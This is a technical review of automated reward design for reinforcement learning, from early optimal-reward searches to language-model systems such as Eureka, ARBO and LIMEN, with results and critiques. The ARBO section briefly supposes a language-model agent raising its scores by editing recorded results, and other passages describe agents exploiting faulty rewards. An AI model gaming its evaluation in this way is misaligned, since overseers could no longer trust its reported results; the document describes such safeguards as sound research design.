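The grid game that Booth and colleagues gave their participants comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). In the original version, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. As before, the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, and a thirsty agent cannot eat.

Each reward function again consisted of four numbers, here between −1 and 1, and the researchers tried 3,240 combinations. For each one, they simulated many lives with food and water in different corners, using several learning rates and amounts of random exploration. Even one life per combination would come to 243 million steps. This reward function did best:

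| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is also thirsty. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, so it avoids about 0.4 in penalties even if the agent never reaches the food. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had this kind of penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some others kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely.

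The task metric already favours drinking, since an agent that never drinks soon can't eat, but the agent takes a long time to learn this. It uses Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, and estimates the value of each action in each state separately. The first time the agent eats, only the value of eating in that cell rises. On later visits, the higher value spreads backwards one step at a time. The water is at least five moves from the food, so the agent has to cover the route repeatedly before its estimates favour drinking. With the thirst penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks.

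This delay matters because Singh and colleagues score the agent over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. Their optimal reward function maximises the expected value of F(h), where h is the agent's complete history in an environment drawn at random from a given set. A reward that helps the agent learn sooner therefore scores higher, even if an agent with unlimited time would end up with the same policy under the task metric.

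The small negative numbers probably also help, by making the agent explore. Its value estimates start near 0, so a negative reward makes each action it tries look worse than the untried ones, which it then tries. A reward of 0 doesn't have this effect, and the simplest reward function, which is positive when the agent has eaten and 0 otherwise, did very poorly.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the task metric stayed at zero whatever the agent did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents trained on it learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared.

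Opening empty boxes looks like curiosity, or what psychologists call intrinsic motivation. This means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, which differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success.

### Search before language models

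Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. If each parameter has ten possible values, a reward function with four parameters has 10,000 versions, and one with ten parameters has 10 billion.

Genetic programming tries far fewer reward functions than exhaustive search. It keeps a population of programs, tests each one, and produces the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied it to the hungry–thirsty game with PushGP, a system that can in principle express any computable function. The evolved reward functions used only hunger and thirst, and they beat the best one from the exhaustive search, which had been limited to a fixed set of values.

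Niekum then added the agent's position to the programs' inputs. This search fell behind at first, but overtook the simpler one after about ten generations. Adding two or four variables of random numbers slowed progress only slightly, so the search was also learning which features to ignore.

Niekum contrasts evolved rewards with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. An evolved reward defines a different problem, which the agent may find easier to solve. No theorem guarantees that solving it also solves the original task, so the designer has to rely on the measured score.

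Aleksandra Faust, Anthony Francis and Dar Mehta applied evolutionary search to larger tasks in 2019. An engineer supplied the terms of the reward, and the search tuned their weights by training a population of agents and scoring each on the task objective. The tuned rewards improved on the baselines in four simulated robot tasks, with the largest gains on the more complex tasks. However, this kind of search cannot add a term that the engineer left out.

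Evolutionary methods use only each candidate's score, while a gradient also gives the direction in which to change each parameter. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis used gradients to adjust the reward functions of agents that plan a few steps ahead. Such an agent can choose actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with the reward's parameters, which lets the algorithm estimate how a small change to each parameter would alter the agent's actions and, through them, the designer's objective. It adjusts the parameters while the agent is acting, so it does not have to start a new agent for every candidate.

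Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh extended the idea in 2018 to agents that learn by adjusting a neural network. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and η those of a second network that produces an intrinsic reward. The learning rates α and β set how far the parameters move. Each round has two steps:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_total(θ, η)

η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task(θ′)

The first step trains the policy to increase J_total, the return from the task reward plus the intrinsic reward. The second step changes the intrinsic reward so that the first step would have produced a policy with a higher J_task, the return from the task reward alone. For example, if the task rewards opening doors, and a larger bonus for picking up keys would have led to a policy that opens more of them, the second step increases the bonus.

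This improved performance on most, but not all, of the video games and simulated robots tested. However, the second step looks only one policy update ahead and needs some task reward. If the agent never succeeds, J_task doesn't indicate which way to change η. Someone who knows what a key is for could suggest the bonus before the agent has opened any doors, and a language model can supply some of that knowledge.

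### The loop with a language model

Eureka, the 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, made reward search with language models widely known. Its loop has five stages: generate, verify, train, evaluate, and select and revise.

Eureka generates candidate reward functions by giving GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the agent's observations. The prompt contains general advice on writing rewards, but no template or finished examples. GPT-4 has to return a Python function that computes the total reward and lists each component separately. The function may use only variables that already exist in the environment. Eureka does not change the agent's observations, whereas LIMEN searches over observations and rewards together.

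Some candidates do not run, for example because of a misspelt variable or mismatched data types. Eureka deals with this by requesting 16 candidates per round. If each had an 80% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time. In every environment tested, at least one candidate in the first round ran.

Eureka then trains a separate agent on each working candidate and scores the agent with the task metric. For a running humanoid, the metric is forward progress, and for a robot arm opening a cabinet, it is whether the door has opened past a set point. Every run uses the same training settings, which the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the human-written rewards. If anything, this puts Eureka at a disadvantage.

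Finally, Eureka selects the best candidate of the round and returns its code to the language model, along with the values of each reward component and the task metric at intervals during training. Eureka also advises the model to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a component whose value hardly changes, and to rescale one that is much larger than the others. The model then writes 16 new versions, and the loop repeats for five rounds.

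In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft had a term for the orientation and another for the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip. It simply added d to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A later version used e^(−10d), which is largest when d is 0, and subtracted a penalty for spinning at speeds ω above 0.5:

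0.2 × e^(−5(ω − 0.5)).

The penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at ω = 1.5, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. Eureka selects a reward by how well the trained agent performs, so an illogical term can remain if it does little harm.

The summaries and the repeated rounds both contributed to the results. When the researchers returned only the task metric, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single round of 32.

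In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, so the 83% seems to include ties. Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen in a simulated hand, a task that had no existing reward. Training on this task from scratch failed, so Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions.

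The loop can improve only what the task metric measures. In a separate test, a person replaced the automatic summaries with comments in everyday language on how a humanoid was running. The resulting agent ran slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred how it moved.

### From simulation to a physical robot

A simulated robot can raise its score by straining its motors or moving in ways that would break a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended Eureka to physical robots in three steps.

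First, they added a safety instruction to the prompt, so that GPT-4 included terms for smooth, stable movement when it wrote the reward. An engineer could instead add these terms afterwards as penalties, but a penalty that outweighs the other terms can make the robot too cautious to do the task.

The second step prepares for domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many versions of the simulator that vary properties such as friction, weight and motor strength. The aim is for the policy to cope with the real world, which matches none of these versions exactly. DrEureka takes the policy trained under normal physics, changes one property at a time, and records the lowest and highest values at which the robot still succeeds.

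In the third step, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and picks ranges within those limits. For a walking robot, it used only the lower half of the allowed range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task was not about bouncing. DrEureka trains policies on 16 such sets of properties and ranges.

The researchers tested the policies on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second.

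| Design | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka alone | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka without the measured limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The policy from plain Eureka could not walk outside the simulator. The measured limits mattered as much as the reward, because without them 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' safety cut-off. The average is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best result, because finding the best policy required trying all 16 on the robot.

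The robot also balanced and walked on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward function or physics settings. It stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory and for more than four minutes outdoors, even though the simulator could not accurately model the soft, bouncy ball.

### What should a search remember?

Eureka carries little information from one round to the next. Each prompt contains only one earlier reward function and its training summary, so a mistake from round one can recur in round four. The search can also lose a useful term when it rejects the reward function containing it.

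REvolve, by Rishi Hazra and colleagues (2025), keeps a population of reward functions instead. To create new ones, it selects parents, favouring those with high scores, and has a language model either alter one or combine two. The original version uses human feedback to judge the results, while later comparisons use an automatic variant based on the task metric.

Monte Carlo tree search, a method well known from programs that play Go, keeps weaker candidates available as well. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards tried so far in a tree, in which each reward branches off from the one it revises. To decide where to continue, RF-Agent scores each branch:

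Q + λ [√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v].

Q is the value of the branch, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert policy. This term helps early in the search, when most candidates score close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

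Suppose a parent has 11 visits. Branch A has a value of 0.8 and 10 visits, while branch B has a value of 0.5 and one visit. If we leave out v, the scores at λ = 0.4 are 1.08 for A and 1.39 for B, so the search explores B. At λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.87 for A and 0.72 for B, so the search returns to A.

RF-Agent then has the language model write new rewards in five ways. It can change a reward's components, adjust its weights, borrow from high-scoring rewards, reason about the series of revisions that led to the current reward, or write a deliberately different one. On seven simulated robot tasks with GPT-4o, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. A score of 1 matches the performance of the human-written reward, and 0 matches that of training directly on the task metric.

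### Rejecting candidates before training

A search can also save time by rejecting bad rewards before training on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which asks a language model for one candidate reward at a time and requests another if the code does not run. After the first training run, CARD has recordings of successful and failed attempts, and it calculates what each new reward would have given them. If the successes don't usually earn more than the failures, CARD skips training and sends the language model an explanation.

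CARD compares the average reward per step, because failed attempts often collect more reward simply because they last longer. But the agent learns to maximize the total. In the ten-step corridor with a bonus of 0.1 per forward step, walking to the goal earns 2.0 in ten steps, or 0.2 per step. Shuttling back and forth earns 5.0 in 100 steps, or 0.05 per step. The faulty reward therefore passes CARD's test, though it would fail a comparison of totals and an agent trained on it would shuttle.

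The test can still remove candidates whose ranking is clearly wrong. CARD revised its reward in only two rounds, and on 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks, its agents did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert rewards.

### Replacing the task metric with a visual judge

The task metric may show that a humanoid delivered a package but not that it threw the package. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a vision-language model watch videos of the trained agent. The system, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and placing both hands on it. The vision-language model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

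In the package task, one version of the humanoid pushed the box with its torso. The judge detected the weak hand contact, and RDA multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right 0, the agent gets no reward for moving the box, whereas averaging the two values would still give it 45% of that reward.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, while RDA's success rate was slightly lower. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction-following scores and GPT-5 was the judge inside RDA, so some of the gain could reflect preferences the two models share, although the videos of thrown packages show that the problem is real. Selecting by a visual judge also brings back the risk of false positives, which a task metric read directly from the simulator avoids.

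### An agent that reads the whole history

All the methods so far follow a fixed rule for choosing which past results the language model receives. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that such rules leave many of these results unused. In one tree search, 79% of the 128 candidates never appeared in a later prompt.

ARBO, a method published in September 2026, lets a language-model agent decide what to read. The agent works in a folder that contains every candidate, its score, its training curves and any error messages. It searches these files with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong, and writes the next batch of candidates. Training and scoring happen outside the folder, and the agent can neither run the evaluation nor alter the recorded results. Otherwise, it might raise scores by editing the results instead of improving the reward functions.

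A script still decides when the agent tries new designs and when it improves its best one, because an agent that made this choice itself may keep refining its best reward. ARBO instructs the agent to try new designs for the first five rounds and to improve the best one after that. If 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, ARBO instructs the agent to try new designs again for up to five rounds.

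On ten tasks with a pair of simulated hands, ARBO averaged a success rate of 91.8%. Five earlier methods averaged 70.7%, so ARBO's rate was 29.9% higher in relative terms. It was 16% higher than the rate of the best earlier method, Eureka, which reached 79.2%. ARBO's advantage was much larger on a power-grid task with little feedback, where most of the other methods never completed a single four-week scenario. On traffic-light control, where the agents receive feedback at every step, all the methods performed nearly equally.

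Eureka's second place is surprising, because Gao and colleagues had found RF-Agent clearly better than Eureka on tasks from the same suite. In Li and colleagues' study, RF-Agent averaged 70.7% and REvolve 65.5%. The two studies used different language models and budgets. Li and colleagues also ran Eureka with 4 candidates per round instead of 16, which gave it 32 rounds of revision. Each study ranked its own method first, and the rankings evidently depend a good deal on how the researchers configured the other methods.

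The scores in ARBO's comparison are probably somewhat too high for every method. Each candidate reward had one training run, with the same random seed, and the table gives the best score found. If 128 equally good rewards had a true success rate of 70% and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 83% by chance. Eureka's final comparison avoided this problem by training five new agents on each selected reward.

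### The cost in training runs

| Method | What it keeps | How it chooses the next candidate | Candidates per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The best reward of the last round and its training summary | Revises that reward | 80, repeated five times |
| REvolve | A population of high-scoring rewards | Alters one or combines two | 72 to 512 in later comparisons |
| CARD | The conversation so far and recorded attempts | Revises the latest reward, and trains only if it passes the test | One per round, two rounds of revision |
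| RF-Agent | A tree of all rewards tried | Balances value against number of visits | 80 or 512 |
| RDA | The best reward and a written account of its failures | Revises that reward | 20 or 40 |
| ARBO | Every result and the agent's own notes | The agent decides what to read and write | 72 or 128 |

Eureka's five repetitions used up to 400 training runs per task, or up to 11,600 for all 29 tasks. Each repetition took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, because the simulator runs many copies of the robot at once.

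In ARBO's tests with simulated hands, training and evaluating a candidate took about an hour on average, so a full search of 128 candidates needs about 128 hours of training. For the kettle-pouring task, each candidate took 134 minutes, so a full search would take nearly 12 days if the candidates were run one after another. ARBO uses about 27 times as much text per candidate as Eureka, but the researchers measure the search's computing needs mainly by the number of candidates, because policy training takes far more time than anything else.

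RDA can reduce the amount of training by starting each new agent from the best policy of the previous round. The new agent's score then partly reflects what it learned from the earlier reward, so an agent trained from scratch on the final reward may not reach the same score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent finds better rewards without reducing the need for repeated training. A search of this size would be impractical on a physical robot because nobody can run thousands of copies at once, so these methods depend on a simulator that is fast and accurate enough.

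## How good are the reward functions that language models write?

A reward function can be called good because agents trained on it learn the task, because they outperform agents trained on an expert's reward, or because they behave as the designer intended. There is strong evidence that simulated agents trained on generated rewards can learn tasks they would otherwise fail. Whether generated rewards beat expert ones depends on which expert reward the researchers choose and how many searches they run. The evidence that generated rewards capture the designer's intention is much weaker.

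### Learning a task with a generated reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) tested generated rewards mainly on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and earns a reward only at the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, read a description of each task and wrote a shaped reward, ten times per task. The researchers trained an agent on each reward for 3,000 episodes and measured success over the last 100. In a second condition, the model could revise its reward up to three times after short trial runs.

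| Task | No shaping | One generated reward | After refinement | Hand-made reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The average of 58.3% for DoorKey is misleading because most of the ten agents must have succeeded nearly always or hardly ever. The standard deviation across them was 47 points, close to the maximum for numbers between 0 and 100. To separate the effect of the reward from luck in training, the researchers trained five agents on each of five generated rewards. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation (interval 66% to 100%). For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the estimate was only 7%, so a better reward would probably help less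 there.

Generated rewards helped most on tasks that had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key, and that agents rarely solved with the plain reward alone. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents often reached the goal with the plain reward, and no kind of shaping raised average success. On three harder tasks, average success stayed below 8% with every reward, including the hand-made ones.

### How generated rewards fail

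Wang and colleagues read the failed reward functions and found two recurring faults. In one, which they call reward flooding, a bonus at every step adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each forward step. As in the shaped corridor, the agent learned to collect the bonus instead of finishing. It walked in circles and succeeded in about 5% of episodes.

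The other common fault is misunderstanding the environment's code. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Some generated rewards assigned the wrong meaning to these numbers or used undocumented data fields. These errors disappeared from the accepted functions once the prompt listed every action and field. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

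Refinement can repair such faults, as it did for one DoorKey reward. The first version gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of episodes in its trial run. The language model then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Another revision raised it to 78%, and an agent fully trained on the final version reached 99%.

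### Does refinement deserve the credit?

After each trial run, the system applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20%, it warns the language model of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model also receives its previous code, the trial results and a fixed list of common mistakes. Any of these could explain the improvement, so Wang and colleagues removed them in turn.

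Refinement with only the code and the numerical results reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring the list of common mistakes, but not the specific warnings, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full system was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice, which a designer could put in the first prompt.

The researchers next gave three language models the full description of the environment and the same advice before the first attempt, then compared that first reward with the refined version.

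| Model | Task | First reward | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose. But testing six differences at once makes a lucky result more likely, and none of the six differences passed the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for this. Refinement may still help, because ten runs are too few to detect a moderate improvement when most rewards either work or fail completely. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement helped in four runs and made no difference in six.

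Simply selecting the best of several rewards also worked well compared with refinement. Generating three rewards with the original short prompt and keeping the best one in a trial run reached 92.3% on DoorKey. In another test with Haiku, the researchers generated two rewards, revised the better one twice using only numerical results, and kept the best. This method used as many model calls and training episodes as the full refinement procedure and averaged higher on both tasks, though the differences could again be due to chance.

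The warnings can also make a reward worse. Simulated running robots have no success test, so the system recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The system warned of reward hacking after every trial, and the model kept removing useful terms. On Hopper, refinement with these warnings led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

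### A common test for reward search

It is also unclear which parts of larger search methods help. The studies that introduced RF-Agent and ARBO each ranked their own method first, and they reported conflicting results for Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD to make such comparisons fairer. BIRD represents 14 published methods as settings of one program, so methods that share a step also share the code for it.

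The researchers compared six of these methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R*. R* extends Eureka by recombining parts of earlier rewards and refitting their numerical parameters. The 21 tasks came from four suites. MuJoCo has simple simulated robots, Meta-World has a robot arm at a table, Assistax has a robot arm that helps a person with tasks such as eating, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 agents in five rounds of eight, except for CARD's. CARD trained only four agents because it proposes one reward at a time.

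REvolve did best among the published methods on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the other methods consistently beat another. CARD did worse with a tenth of the training, but not by as much as the researchers expected. RDA, the only one of the six that uses a visual judge instead of a benchmark score, was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

The researchers then took 30 design choices from these methods and their own ideas and added them to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. They tested each choice on nine tasks, with five searches per combination. Only four clearly helped:

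- keeping the version of the agent that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

Neither feedback on each reward component nor tips on reward design clearly helped, although Ma and colleagues had found such feedback valuable in Eureka and similar tips had helped Haiku. Opus 5 may need less guidance than the older or smaller models in those studies, but BIRD did not test this because the researchers did not vary the model.

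Later rounds of search also brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. When Eureka generated 16 candidates in total, one round of 16 and many smaller rounds performed about equally well on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback seems to help when the first attempts leave room for improvement.

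To see how the rewards changed, the researchers measured their distance from the benchmark's own reward. The measure ignores potential-based shaping, and a distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies. On Meta-World, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 away, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. They did not get closer over five rounds, and closer rewards did not reliably produce better agents. A search can therefore improve the agent without recovering the benchmark's reward.

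### A simple recipe beats the published methods

The researchers also searched for a better search method, starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last one, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and the search keeps the version of each agent that scores highest on that agent's own reward. The visual judge gives finer-grained scores and receives measurements of the robot's state along with the images. Finally, the search replaces its current best reward only when another beats it.

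A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own measure instead of the visual judge's rating. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and clearly beat REvolve. ERA-U came second and clearly beat RDA, but its lead over REvolve was not clear.

The two versions kept their ranks when the researchers excluded the four tasks on which they had tried 24 configurations, and also when they excluded every task used in development. This is evidence that the recipe does not suit only those tasks. The best method still varied by task: ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks left after excluding one that every method solved, and earlier methods were best on seven.

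### Which expert did the reward beat?

In the Eureka study, the "human" reward is the reward that came with each benchmark task. Ma and colleagues treat it as expert work because active researchers wrote it for tasks they had designed. That is reasonable, but benchmark designers may stop improving a reward once agents can learn from it. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, most practitioners considered their own final reward sub-optimal.

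The quality of the human reward strongly affects the comparison. In the RDA study by Lee and colleagues, agents trained on hand-written dense rewards for four humanoid tasks succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 42% for RDA. On 12 tabletop tasks with better hand-written rewards, the gap was smaller, with 74% success for the hand-written rewards and 90% for RDA. Gao and colleagues looked separately at tasks where the expert's reward already led to high success. On three of these (placing an object, removing a bottle cap and stacking blocks), Eureka and REvolve each achieved less than half of the expert reward's performance.

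The racing game *Gran Turismo* provides a harder test. Sony's agent GT Sophy has beaten top human players, and specialists refined its reward function over a long period. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match GT Sophy from a one-sentence instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. A full search had four rounds. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents, and a person commented on the winner.

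The researchers ran ten searches and tested the final agents in races against 19 computer-controlled cars. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. With feedback from a person, all ten searches produced agents within these limits, and three of the agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. Generated rewards can therefore beat a carefully tuned one, but most searches did not produce one that did, and the more successful setup used human feedback.

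### How much do results vary between searches?

The best result from several searches can be very different from a typical one. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) measured both in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, which introduced LEARN-Opt, a method that needs neither the simulator's code nor a task metric. A language model reads a written description of the robot and its goal, then writes the rewards and three programs for judging the trained agents. Each program has its own metric and ranking rule, and the three vote on the best candidate.

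Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten full searches per task with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. They then trained new agents on each final reward with four new random seeds. For three of the five tasks, the table compares the average of the ten rewards with the best one. Ant is a four-legged robot, and "drawer open" is the share of steps on which a robot arm has the drawer open far enough.

| Source of the reward | Ant speed, average / best | Humanoid speed, average / best | Drawer open, average / best |
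|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 7.04 | 5.79 | 0.36 |
| Eureka | 5.55 / 7.82 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 0.07 / 0.26 |
| LEARN-Opt | 5.30 / 8.07 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 0.15 / 0.52 |
| LEARN-Opt with a supplied metric | 7.01 / 7.49 | 4.53 / 5.14 | 0.16 / 0.54 |

On all five tasks, the reward functions from both Eureka and LEARN-Opt were on average worse than the simulator's default, though the best of ten often beat it. A single search would therefore usually have produced a worse reward function than the default, at least with this small language model.

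Supplying a task metric mainly made LEARN-Opt more reliable on some tasks. For Ant, it raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation across searches from 2.50 to 0.41. It made almost no difference to LEARN-Opt on the drawer task, and Eureka failed that task even with the metric. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure to a mismatch between the goal and the information about the task in the simulator's code.

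LEARN-Opt's best results also depend on the researchers' own measures of speed, distance or success, which its searches did not use. The researchers used these measures to identify the best of the ten rewards, and a user without such a measure would have no equally reliable way to do so. Training with LEARN-Opt's best drawer reward gave a score of 0.82 with the random seed used in the search but an average of only 0.52 with new seeds.

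### High scores and strange behaviour

In RDA's package task, the humanoid already reached the target every time early in the search, but a vision-language model scored it only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. Later revisions raised this score to 0.68 while the success rate stayed at 100%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small human study of this problem. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the agent completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, whether it did so naturally (as they would expect). The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores, where 1 means the same ranking.

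| Suite | Clips | Correlation with the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' scores averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the benchmark's. The arm often appeared to be in the right place, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the person. On HumanoidBench, the raters' scores averaged 0.10 and the benchmark's 0.33, because the benchmark's reference reward credits upright forward movement that the raters did not consider walking or crawling.

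Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether the training algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similar rewards. The benchmark's own reward is therefore at least part of the problem, and any search that ranks candidates by it will favour the same behaviour.

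In an Assistax task, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward based on human preferences. That score could have served as a warning, but the search did not use it.

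The study had only two raters, both involved in the research, so it does not show how people in general would judge these agents. Their completion ratings agreed well on the 24 clips that both rated (a correlation of 0.83), but their naturalness ratings agreed less (0.54 on 17 clips). The finding for HumanoidBench is firmer, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Across all suites, only 11 of the 75 clips that the raters considered complete or nearly complete looked clearly unnatural.

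A visual judge is not yet a reliable substitute for these ratings. On high-scoring policies, Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, until people noticed and re-rendered them. Giving it measurements such as speed and contact force would help with facts the video does not show. But an instruction such as "walk forward" may still leave out part of what the designer wants, such as not flailing the arms. The researchers expect stronger searches to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless the objective or the feedback covers how the agent moves.

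## Can observations and rewards be designed together?

Most methods for automating reward design keep the agent's observations fixed, and most methods for learning observations assume that a reward already exists. But the two choices interact, because an agent can act only on what it observes and learn only from the rewards it receives.

The grid with the key shows why a better reward may not help. An agent that observes only its column needs seven moves on average, while one that also observes the key needs three. If the designer adds a potential-based bonus for picking up the key, the first agent's reward depends on whether it has the key, but its policy still cannot use that information. Such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent still needs seven moves on average.

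Good observations cannot make up for a missing reward either. In a long corridor with a reward only at the far end, an untrained agent rarely gets there, even if it observes its exact position.

If a task needs both a better observation map and a better reward, a designer who changes one at a time may see no improvement from either. A joint search looks for the observation map φ and reward function R that together maximise

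E[F(A(φ, R))].

As before, A is the training algorithm and F the task metric. The E averages over random differences between training runs.

### How LIMEN searches

In May 2026, Jaswal and colleagues published LIMEN, a system that carries out this search. The designer supplies a description of the task, documentation of the simulator's variables, and a measure of success. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then writes two Python functions. One turns the simulator's state into a list of up to 512 numbers for the agent to observe. The other computes a reward from the state, the action, and the next state.

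LIMEN checks that both functions run and return outputs of the right shape. On gridworld tasks, it also trains an agent briefly and drops the candidate if success stays below a threshold of 1% to 5%. It then trains three agents from scratch on each surviving candidate and scores the candidate by their average success rate.

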